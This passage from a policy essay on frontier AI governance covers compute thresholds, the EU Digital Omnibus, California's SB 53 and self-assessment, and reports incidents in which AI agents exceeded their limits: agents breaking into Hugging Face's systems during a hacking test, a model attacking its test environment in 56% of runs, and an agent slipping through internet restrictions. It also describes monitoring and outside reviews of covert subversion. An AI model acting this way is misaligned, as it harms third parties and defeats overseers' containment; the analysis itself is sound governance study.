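Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so it upheld the definition. The Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a court today would probably decide for itself which definition fits the statute better.

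LawAI thinks Congress could avoid this problem by explicitly giving an agency the power to define a frontier model. But if Congress authorised the agency only to update a compute figure, a court might not let the agency switch to a better measure. Opponents could challenge very broad discretion by arguing that Congress had handed over decisions it should have made itself. Justice Gorsuch has suggested that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details.

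European law draws a similar line. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave the Commission new powers to change "non-essential elements" of the rules by delegated act. Such limits on delegation are one reason the layers differ in law roughly as Hall would expect. Legislatures can fairly safely let officials set a number but may not be able to let them design the duties, so numbers are often easier to amend. A legislature can also choose not to delegate the numbers, as California did in SB 53, which gave its department only an advisory role. The American limits on delegation described here are federal, so they do not explain that choice.

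### What the Omnibus moved

The 2026 amendment, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the best test so far of how easily legislators can change an AI law. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the rules on high-risk AI were due to apply.

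| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes, where developers test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
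| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The legislators kept the Act's risk classes. The Act still bans some practices, puts demanding rules on high-risk systems, requires transparency from certain others and treats general-purpose models separately. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that duties for the largest models continued on schedule. The Omnibus also didn't change Article 51, which contains the 10^25 threshold, but that is weak evidence that legislators support the figure, since they knew the Commission could change it without them.

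Legislators kept the risk classes but changed which systems some of them cover. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety, so some systems are no longer high-risk. Legislators also moved machinery to a different part of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028 (Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

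They also changed some of the architecture. The Commission's AI Office became the only supervisor for more kinds of AI system, including those built into very large online platforms. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the old text required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The Commission no longer needs an implementing act, a formal decision that involves national governments, to approve a code of practice. It now publishes its own assessment of whether the code is adequate, so a revised code should face one fewer obstacle.

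Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly gained time. Raposo had argued that the Act regulates too much and asks too much of high-risk systems, and from that point of view the EU has postponed the burden without removing it. Others wanted to keep the high-risk rules because they protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the survival of these rules does not show that they are locked in.

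Legislators also had a deadline for changing the high-risk dates. Technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready, so the rules would have applied from August 2026 without the support companies needed to follow them. Legislators had to act before then or accept an outcome few of them wanted. Nothing comparable happens if nobody revises the compute thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26. A number may therefore be easier to change when leaving it alone would cause obvious problems on a known date.

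### Two documents for one company

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where this differs from the law. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it added its Frontier Governance Framework to the Preparedness Framework.

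This arrangement allows a company to drop a danger from one document while keeping it in the other. Anthropic's voluntary policy appears to have had no category for radiological, nuclear or cyber threats since its February 2026 rewrite, but its compliance framework covers all three. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI says its 2026 governance framework covers harmful manipulation, a closely related risk. It probably does so because of the European code, which mentions manipulation, as SB 53 does not.

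The laws therefore seem to make companies keep addressing some categories of danger that they have voluntarily dropped. In California, this is in large part because the definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with nuclear weapons. A company whose compliance framework ignored such weapons would have difficulty claiming that it described how it manages catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so this part of its definition probably doesn't cover a criminal who closely directs a model while breaking into a hospital's computers. Anthropic's heading of "cyber offense" is broader. If Anthropic narrowed it, SB 53 might protect only the part about autonomous attacks, though the European code also names cyber offence as a risk.

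A company can also keep a risk category in its framework while weakening the protections against it. Under SB 53, it could keep radiological weapons in the framework but raise the threshold so far that no model would meet it for years. If the change was material, the company would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but would not need anyone's approval.

Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent developers from abandoning their transparency commitments "quietly". The publication rule makes this plausible, since Zhu found many changes that companies had not announced. But the law requires a justification for a material modification, not a marked-up copy, so a company could explain the main reason for a revision and leave readers to find the smaller changes themselves. The company would also be the first to judge which changes were material.

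The separation may make voluntary promises less enforceable as well. California can penalise a developer that fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. By naming a separate document as its compliance framework, Anthropic has presumably tried to keep its voluntary policy outside this rule. The law defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the state's attorney general could perhaps argue that the voluntary policy counts too. Even if that argument failed, a company could face a penalty for a materially misleading statement about how it manages these risks.

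Anthropic and OpenAI might have kept protections against these dangers without the laws, since both say that their legal documents largely reflect what they were already doing. The laws may also have made it easier to shorten the voluntary policies, because a company can remove a category from one document and point out that the other still covers it. Anthropic's compliance framework was already public when the company rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026.

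## Model-level triggers, release-point duties and self-assessment under strain

The companies' voluntary and legal documents are designed in much the same way. Whether a rule applies usually depends on some property of a model, many of the main duties fall due at the model's release, and developers judge their own models and compliance. All three design choices came under strain between 2024 and 2026. By late 2026, companies and legislatures had added new rules alongside each choice but had not abandoned any of the three.

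### Compute triggers and the entity-based alternative

Legislators had good reasons to make their laws depend on training compute. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, noted that for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with ability. It is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Because these runs need large clusters of advanced chips, governments could ask the clusters' owners to help identify the relevant models.

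Toner and Fist doubted that compute would be enough by itself for long. New methods might need less of it, and developers would have a reason to count it in ways that kept the total low. They compared this to how many people split large payments into smaller ones because American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that new methods have already weakened the link between training compute and ability. A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then adjusts its behaviour in post-training. When compute thresholds first appeared, pretraining used about 99% of training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering, using reinforcement learning,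 a method that rewards good results. By 2025 observers estimated that post-training used 10–20% of training compute, and many expected its share to grow.

A simple example shows why it matters which compute a law counts. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining:

- if pretraining is 99% of the total, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold of 10^26
- if pretraining is 80% of the total, the total is about 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold

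A law that counted only pretraining would not cover the model in either case. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also count later training, so they would cover it in the second case.

This fixes only part of the problem. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute, so two models with the same total training compute may differ greatly in what they can do. Models like o1 also give better answers when they have more time to think, but the thresholds leave out inference compute, which is used to run a model after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an OpenAI researcher who claimed in a lecture that the gain from this kind of reasoning was comparable to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency.

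A training-compute threshold could miss capable smaller models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released alongside o1, could outperform many leading models at coding, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP. Developers can also run dozens of small models in parallel on one task. Such a group is not necessarily safer than one large model just because each member took less compute to train.

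Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and it is unclear how much of that compute should count. If a model keeps learning after release, counting all the compute used to run it would put far too many models over the threshold. Two states with the same threshold could count compute differently and so disagree about whether their laws cover a particular model.

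These problems have probably done little harm so far. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today. But they worry that as compute gets cheaper, ordinary models will cross it too, leaving regulators with less attention for the models that matter most.

They propose an entity-level trigger instead. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one, though the amount is only illustrative. They expect this test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. It should also be easier for legislators without technical training to follow.

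Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with financial services. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's later conduct rarely makes it more dangerous, so American law mainly regulates each drug. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so the law often regulates the bank. AI developers seem closer to banks in this respect. A developer could let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Rules about the properties of models would not address any of these failures.

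An entity-level law could also avoid having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine existing models, and it is hard to say when the result is new enough to need a report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models, and file extra reports when they make a decision that could greatly increase ability or risk.

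They are cautious about a third option, a trigger that depends directly on dangerous abilities. Experts still disagree about how to recognise such abilities, and a developer would have a reason not to look for them if finding one brought it under the law. Williams and Freund saw a similar incentive in Anthropic's old policy.

Entity-level triggers have weaknesses too. A developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, although courts can already treat related companies as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that this would be easy to spot. More seriously, dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. But a compute threshold would also miss many of these models, so the problem is a weak reason to keep compute as the trigger.

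The better argument for a compute threshold is practical, since developers can estimate their compute in advance. The threshold also identifies which models need a report, whereas a spending test identifies only the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that nobody has found a model-level trigger that is a better proxy for risk.

In the United States, SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine the two approaches by adding a revenue test for their heavier duties. Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the act was modelled on SB 53 and uses the same $500 million figure.

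The revenue test differs greatly from Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal because it only narrows the group that the model-level trigger has already selected. These laws do not cover a rich developer whose models all stay below the compute threshold, and their heavier duties do not apply to a laboratory that trains a huge model but has not yet sold much. A spending test could cover both developers.

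Once a large developer is covered, however, some of the duties concern the whole company. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists internal governance and cybersecurity among the subjects that an Illinois framework must address. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe combining a model-level trigger with company-level duties as a possible intermediate step.

OpenAI has been promoting a different measure. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on capability for the few well-resourced laboratories that develop the most capable systems. By 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure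 of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

Unlike compute, perplexity measures something a model can do. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is also one of the main weaknesses of pretraining compute. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. Even if governments adopted the proposal, the trigger would still be a property of a model.

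### Duties that fall due at release

Release is a sensible time to require protection against misuse, because criminals generally can't use a model until they have access to it. Release is also public, so outsiders can tell when a duty is due. But a model that acts on its own can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI separated these two dangers in its September account of Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and said that the second arises during internal development as well as after release.

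The main rules already contained some earlier duties before the incidents of 2026.

| Rules | At or before release | Earlier or at regular intervals |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report on each new frontier model | Framework must cover risks from internal use; regular summaries to the state |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Report on new or substantially modified models | Framework must cover risks from internal use |
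| European code of practice | Report on each model before it goes on the market | Lighter assessments during development |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards for models at the High level | Safeguards during development at the Critical level; some before large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | – | Risk reports that include some internal models |

Duties that apply before release are often narrower than those that apply at release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies the company's legal risk procedures to released models and "in some cases" to models used internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. A developer that must assess the risks of internal use also may not have to adopt particular protections.

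METR found that companies' policies typically call for evaluating models during training as well as before and after deployment. But the testing itself went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the model involved as unreleased. A duty that fell due at release could not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's framework did require safeguards during development, but only for a model at the Critical level. Astra was the first model the company placed there, and it took no part in the attack.

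OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the company already had suitable protections but was not using them at the stage where they were needed. OpenAI also built a simulated version of the test to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, tried to do so in 56% of tests run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, from conditions it designed.

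eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations' systems during evaluations.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. As a first response, OpenAI said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its existing framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks.

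Other changes went further than the framework required. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and said it was holding back its largest planned run. It now wanted stronger evidence throughout training that models behaved as intended.

The company also extended its monitoring, which had focused on the internal deployments and training runs it thought most dangerous and had left out some runs in which models used tools. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and of any use of Astra with tools. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covered,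 so duties during development can add substantially to compute use even when nothing goes wrong.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, but in September an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company paused training of its most capable models (thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases usually support decisions to deploy a system, but OpenAI proposed using them for decisions to continue training.

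卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed procedure:

1. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team replies.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
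4. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, a prepared plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect immediately.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning and did not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

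OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers more of a model's development. It describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to people outside the company. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI also said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools, and that it thought developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

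This counts as a change of architecture under the earlier test, because staff have to produce and review safety evidence at a different time. OpenAI made most of the change within four months, without needing any government's permission. It kept the review before release, which is still useful against misuse.

The new duties could be hard to keep for the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its implied pause commitment. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would remove this disadvantage for more careful companies. Without them, OpenAI may face pressure to approve training runs more quickly, even if its written procedure stays the same.

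No legislature seems to have moved its main duties to an earlier stage in response. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, too early to take account of the Hugging Face incident. Lehane has proposed requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly if, during development or testing, a model breaks through the organisation's security and gets into protected systems or data. This duty would apply whether or not the developer ever released the model. It would help victims respond, but it would apply only after a break-in.

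### Developers judging themselves

Self-assessment began partly because nobody was better placed to do it. In 2023 Toner and Fist found that there were no agreed tests for dangerous abilities and that government agencies had little expertise in AI. They suggested that developers first report on the tests they were already running, which officials could gradually turn into requirements. Meanwhile, governments could build their own expertise and support independent auditors, so that companies were not "grading their own homework". Two years later, Ball and Ramakrishnan still expected the public to depend on developers for information about their models for the foreseeable future, even if outside testing grew a great deal.

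The weakness was known from the start, but the incidents of 2026 made it more pressing. OpenAI had presumably judged its testing environment safe enough for agents trained to hack, and it was wrong. An outside reviewer might have made the same mistake but would have had less reason to worry about delaying the company's research.

Several measures now give outsiders a larger role. Only the first in the table certainly obliges a developer to accept an outside check.

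| Measure | Role of outsiders | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audit large developers' compliance every year | Law; audits from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Assess AI risks after the state has recognised them as qualified | Passed by the legislature; with the governor in September 2026 |
| California's AB 1405 | Register as AI auditors and meet independence rules | Passed by the legislature; with the governor in September 2026 |
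| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Work inside the company with access similar to an employee's | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | Study training, internal use and safeguards | Voluntary; first phase |
| White House accord | Audit companies' internal controls | Voluntary |

Illinois is the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement for a first audit applies to a large developer from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Employees get an anonymous channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on what the company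 is doing about them.

The audit covers only compliance. The developer still writes its own framework, sets its own capability thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed one. An auditor could find that a developer skipped a promised test or failed to follow its own procedure, but a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could probably pass. The developer also hires the auditor, which is presumably one reason for the rules on conflicts of interest.

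California's two bills address the shortage of competent auditors, without whom an audit requirement is not much use. SB 813 would create a process for recognising organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules on auditors' registration, independence, transparency and accountability. According to Lehane, neither bill would require AI developers to commission an assessment. OpenAI supported both bills, though it would prefer Congress to require assessments under national standards.

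The voluntary agreements go further than Illinois in one respect, because they let outsiders examine models and training directly. In September Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic then reached an agreement with METR that covers office space, hardware and internal tools, and told its employees to share information with METR except in categories it thought had a high risk of leaking, such as the designs of its models (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*).

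OpenAI had by then run a pilot with two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who feared their dismissal would become an excuse to close off outside oversight. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it was still committed to embedding outside assessors (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, so the worst version of the researchers' fear did not come true.

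thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms of Apollo's work. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and examine four claims about whether models might secretly work against the company:

- training did not reward subversion
- demanding tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

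Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

These seem fairly good terms for an outside reviewer. Apollo could embarrass the company by publishing a bad result or reporting that it could not check one. But the published terms don't appear to let it stop a training run or a release. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

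OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Six technology companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Since no law enforces either promise, OpenAI can choose which one to measure itself against, and thezvi worries that it has chosen the weaker one.

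Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Altman and Brockman have proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit. They did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. The proposal would be a real change from self-assessment only if the companies judged one another's evidence rather than their own, and even then it would be far from independent oversight.

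### Additions without replacements

| Choice | What remains | What people have added |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level trigger | Training compute in American and European law | Revenue tests in three American states |
| Release-point duty | Reports and safeguards at release | Reviews and safeguards during training at OpenAI |
| Self-assessment | Developer decides whether a model is safe enough | Audits from 2028; voluntary access for outside assessors |

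An addition can mean different things in these three cases. OpenAI had little reason to remove its release review, since a model that is safe to train may still be dangerous in the hands of a criminal. Mahoney and Thelen's theory predicts that someone who controls a rule alone will tend to replace it or repurpose it. OpenAI controlled its own rule and mostly added to it, but this is at most weak evidence against the theory, because the release review still worked for the danger it was meant to address.

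The model-level trigger is a better candidate for lock-in, because legislators kept adopting it after its defects were known. In 2023 Toner and Fist warned about relying on compute alone, o1 appeared in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois all passed laws with a model-level trigger afterwards. But legislators may simply have preferred it. They wanted a test that developers could apply in advance, and no serious incident is known to have involved a model that fell outside the law because it used too little compute.

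Self-assessment has attracted the most new measures, but the developer still makes the final decision. This is stronger evidence of lock-in than the survival of the release review, because another body could gain the final say only if the developer lost it. Even in OpenAI's new training procedure, its own executives hold the veto. Companies have a clear interest in keeping this power, and each has a reason not to give it up alone because of competition.

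There may also be innocent reasons for keeping self-assessment. Outside assessors are few, and only six people worked on Apollo's first study. A regulator that took over the decision today might depend on the developer for most of its evidence anyway. It will be easier to tell whether self-assessment is locked in once there are enough qualified outside assessors to do the job and companies or legislatures have to decide whether to let them.

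The speed of OpenAI's changes is also weaker evidence than it looks. A public attack on another company created unusual pressure, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that it had responded. These events show that a developer with a strong enough reason can quickly change the point at which its safeguards apply, but not that it would have done so without an incident, or that the new reviews will last when a competitor is ahead. Most of the evidence about timing also comes from one company over a few months, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a legislature could make the same change.

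## How the vocabulary and the framing of the problem have held

Most of the rules that companies and legislatures added in 2026 used familiar terms. OpenAI wrote its new training guidelines for "frontier" models, and New York adopted California's definition of "catastrophic risk". Framing was also the most stable layer in the older regulations and in Anthropic's policy, which makes it an obvious candidate for lock-in. But a term's definition can change while the term stays the same, and a term can be replaced without changing any duties, so this section tracks the definitions of four terms as well as the terms themselves.

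### Four terms and what they leave out

**Frontier model.** Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched a news database for the phrase "frontier AI" and found the first real uses around 2018. Several were in Chinese news reports, where it meant little more than advanced research. The phrase took on a more alarming sense in July 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and many others. They used it for highly capable foundation models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. (A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.)

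The British government copied this definition almost word for word. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Nerlich traces the definition in the September announcement to a July blog post by Anderljung and two colleagues.

Later definitions did not require a model to be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023, used the term for models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. The British government's definition for the Seoul summit, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* adopts, covers models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. California's law uses training compute instead.

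These meanings can cover different models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven frontier models in May 2026, including ones from Mistral and DeepSeek, but Sexton thought only a handful of models had ever passed California's compute threshold. Sexton also cites a projection that 239 models will have passed it by 2030, and most of those could hardly be at the frontier in the ordinary sense.

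California's definition may also leave out the filters, tools and routing software that turn a model into a product, according to a 2026 guide to legal definitions of AI by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no compute threshold, and includes robots, agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help) and groups of agents working together.

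The 2023 executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is good at seriously risky tasks, such as helping non-experts make weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. California's definition of catastrophic risk changed the details but kept all three dangers. Lenhart and colleagues report that the "dual-use" framing also continued after the order was revoked, in proposals from the Department of Commerce and guidance from the US standards agency.

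The required scale of harm varies more. A disaster that caused $5 billion in property damage and no injuries could count as catastrophic under California's law, but would fall far short of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, put the minimum at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this consistent with both California's law and the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters.

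California's definition leaves out harm that builds up through separate events. Suppose a model's bad medical advice killed one person in each of 60 unrelated cases. The total would exceed California's threshold of 50, but the deaths would not count because they did not happen in a single incident or through one of the listed routes.

In banking, "systemic risk" refers to failures that spread through the financial system. The EU's AI Act uses the term for risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but requires them to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. According to Lenhart and colleagues, this requirement caused arguments during work on the code of practice. Older and simpler algorithms also discriminate, so it was unclear whether discrimination by a general-purpose model was specific to its capabilities.

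The finished code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first three are essentially the American list. The European term therefore covers more in the Act than in the part of the code that developers must take most seriously, and the four risks do not include harm from many systems acting together.

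**Capability threshold.** The Seoul commitments were about risk thresholds, and at the same summit 27 countries agreed to develop shared ones. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said this included agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, so the idea of a threshold was already moving from risk to capability.

Later rules went further in that direction. In the passages METR quotes, the European code requires developers to define their risk tiers by model capabilities and merely allows them to add risk estimates. California's law also refers to capability thresholds.

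A capability threshold leaves out much of what determines whether an ability leads to harm, such as who can use the model and how well society can defend itself. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which helped establish the vocabulary, allowed that better defences could take a model out of the frontier category even if its abilities stayed the same.

### What twelve frameworks count as dangerous

METR's December 2025 survey shows how widely companies shared a framing by then. The table counts the dangers METR lists for each of the twelve frameworks.

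| Danger | Frameworks | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattack | 10 | All except Cohere and Naver |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| Discrimination | 2 | Cohere, Nvidia |

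Some of these entries are matters of judgement. For example, Cohere's framework covers malware, which overlaps with cyberattack, and Microsoft's category of advanced autonomy might belong with loss of control.

Cohere and Nvidia, which have no capability thresholds in METR's comparison, show that companies could choose a different framing. Nvidia sorts risks by a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that an independent ethics committee must review any case where Nvidia finds a risk of unlawful discrimination at scale. Cohere includes harm that people cause unintentionally through ordinary use, such as insecure code or an illegally discriminatory decision.

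Both companies sell mainly to other businesses, which presumably worry more about being sued over a hiring tool than about a customer building a weapon. The companies with the most capable models had more reason to worry about weapons. Those companies' frameworks may therefore look alike because they had similar models and concerns, not because any of them felt bound to copy the others.

### How a framing could become hard to change

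A framing can become hard to abandon because people build tests, careers and procedures around it. METR explains that a developer assessing biological risk might work with biologists to write questions, compare the model's answers with those of experts, and run trials in which novices use the model. These staff and tests would be of little use for measuring whether the same model treats job applicants fairly, for which the developer might need employment lawyers and records of real hiring decisions.

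The framework also determines what happens to a test result. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) argues that a benchmark result has no public authority until a document establishes which decision it can support. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives that authority to a test showing that a model can help novices make a biological weapon. If an equally careful study showed that the model systematically underrates Black applicants, the framework would not require a response, although discrimination law or another company policy might.

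Over time, the field's vocabulary and framing could affect what researchers study. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers mainly about AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central.

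The gap is partly a result of the method. Each paper could belong to only one category, and the instructions placed discrimination under ethics and catastrophic risk under safety, so a paper about racial bias would usually count as ethics even if its authors considered it safety work. The classification also relied on titles and abstracts, which may not mention everything a paper covers. But the definitions do not explain the heavy use of automated metrics, which suggests that safety researchers have come to rely on evidence that shows little about effects on people.

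The study cannot show that company frameworks caused this pattern. Most of the frameworks appeared near the end of the period, and researchers may have influenced the companies more than the reverse. Either way, a developer that wanted to broaden its framing would find fewer existing tests for the harms it wanted to add.

### Objections to the framing

Some critics object to the word "frontier". Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting it. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, connected it with American land grabs and gold rushes, in which the idea of open territory gave people permission to exploit the land. They argue that large technology companies use the same idea to excuse a lack of oversight. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation whom Nerlich quotes, complained before the 2023 British summit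 that the government had let the industry set the agenda.

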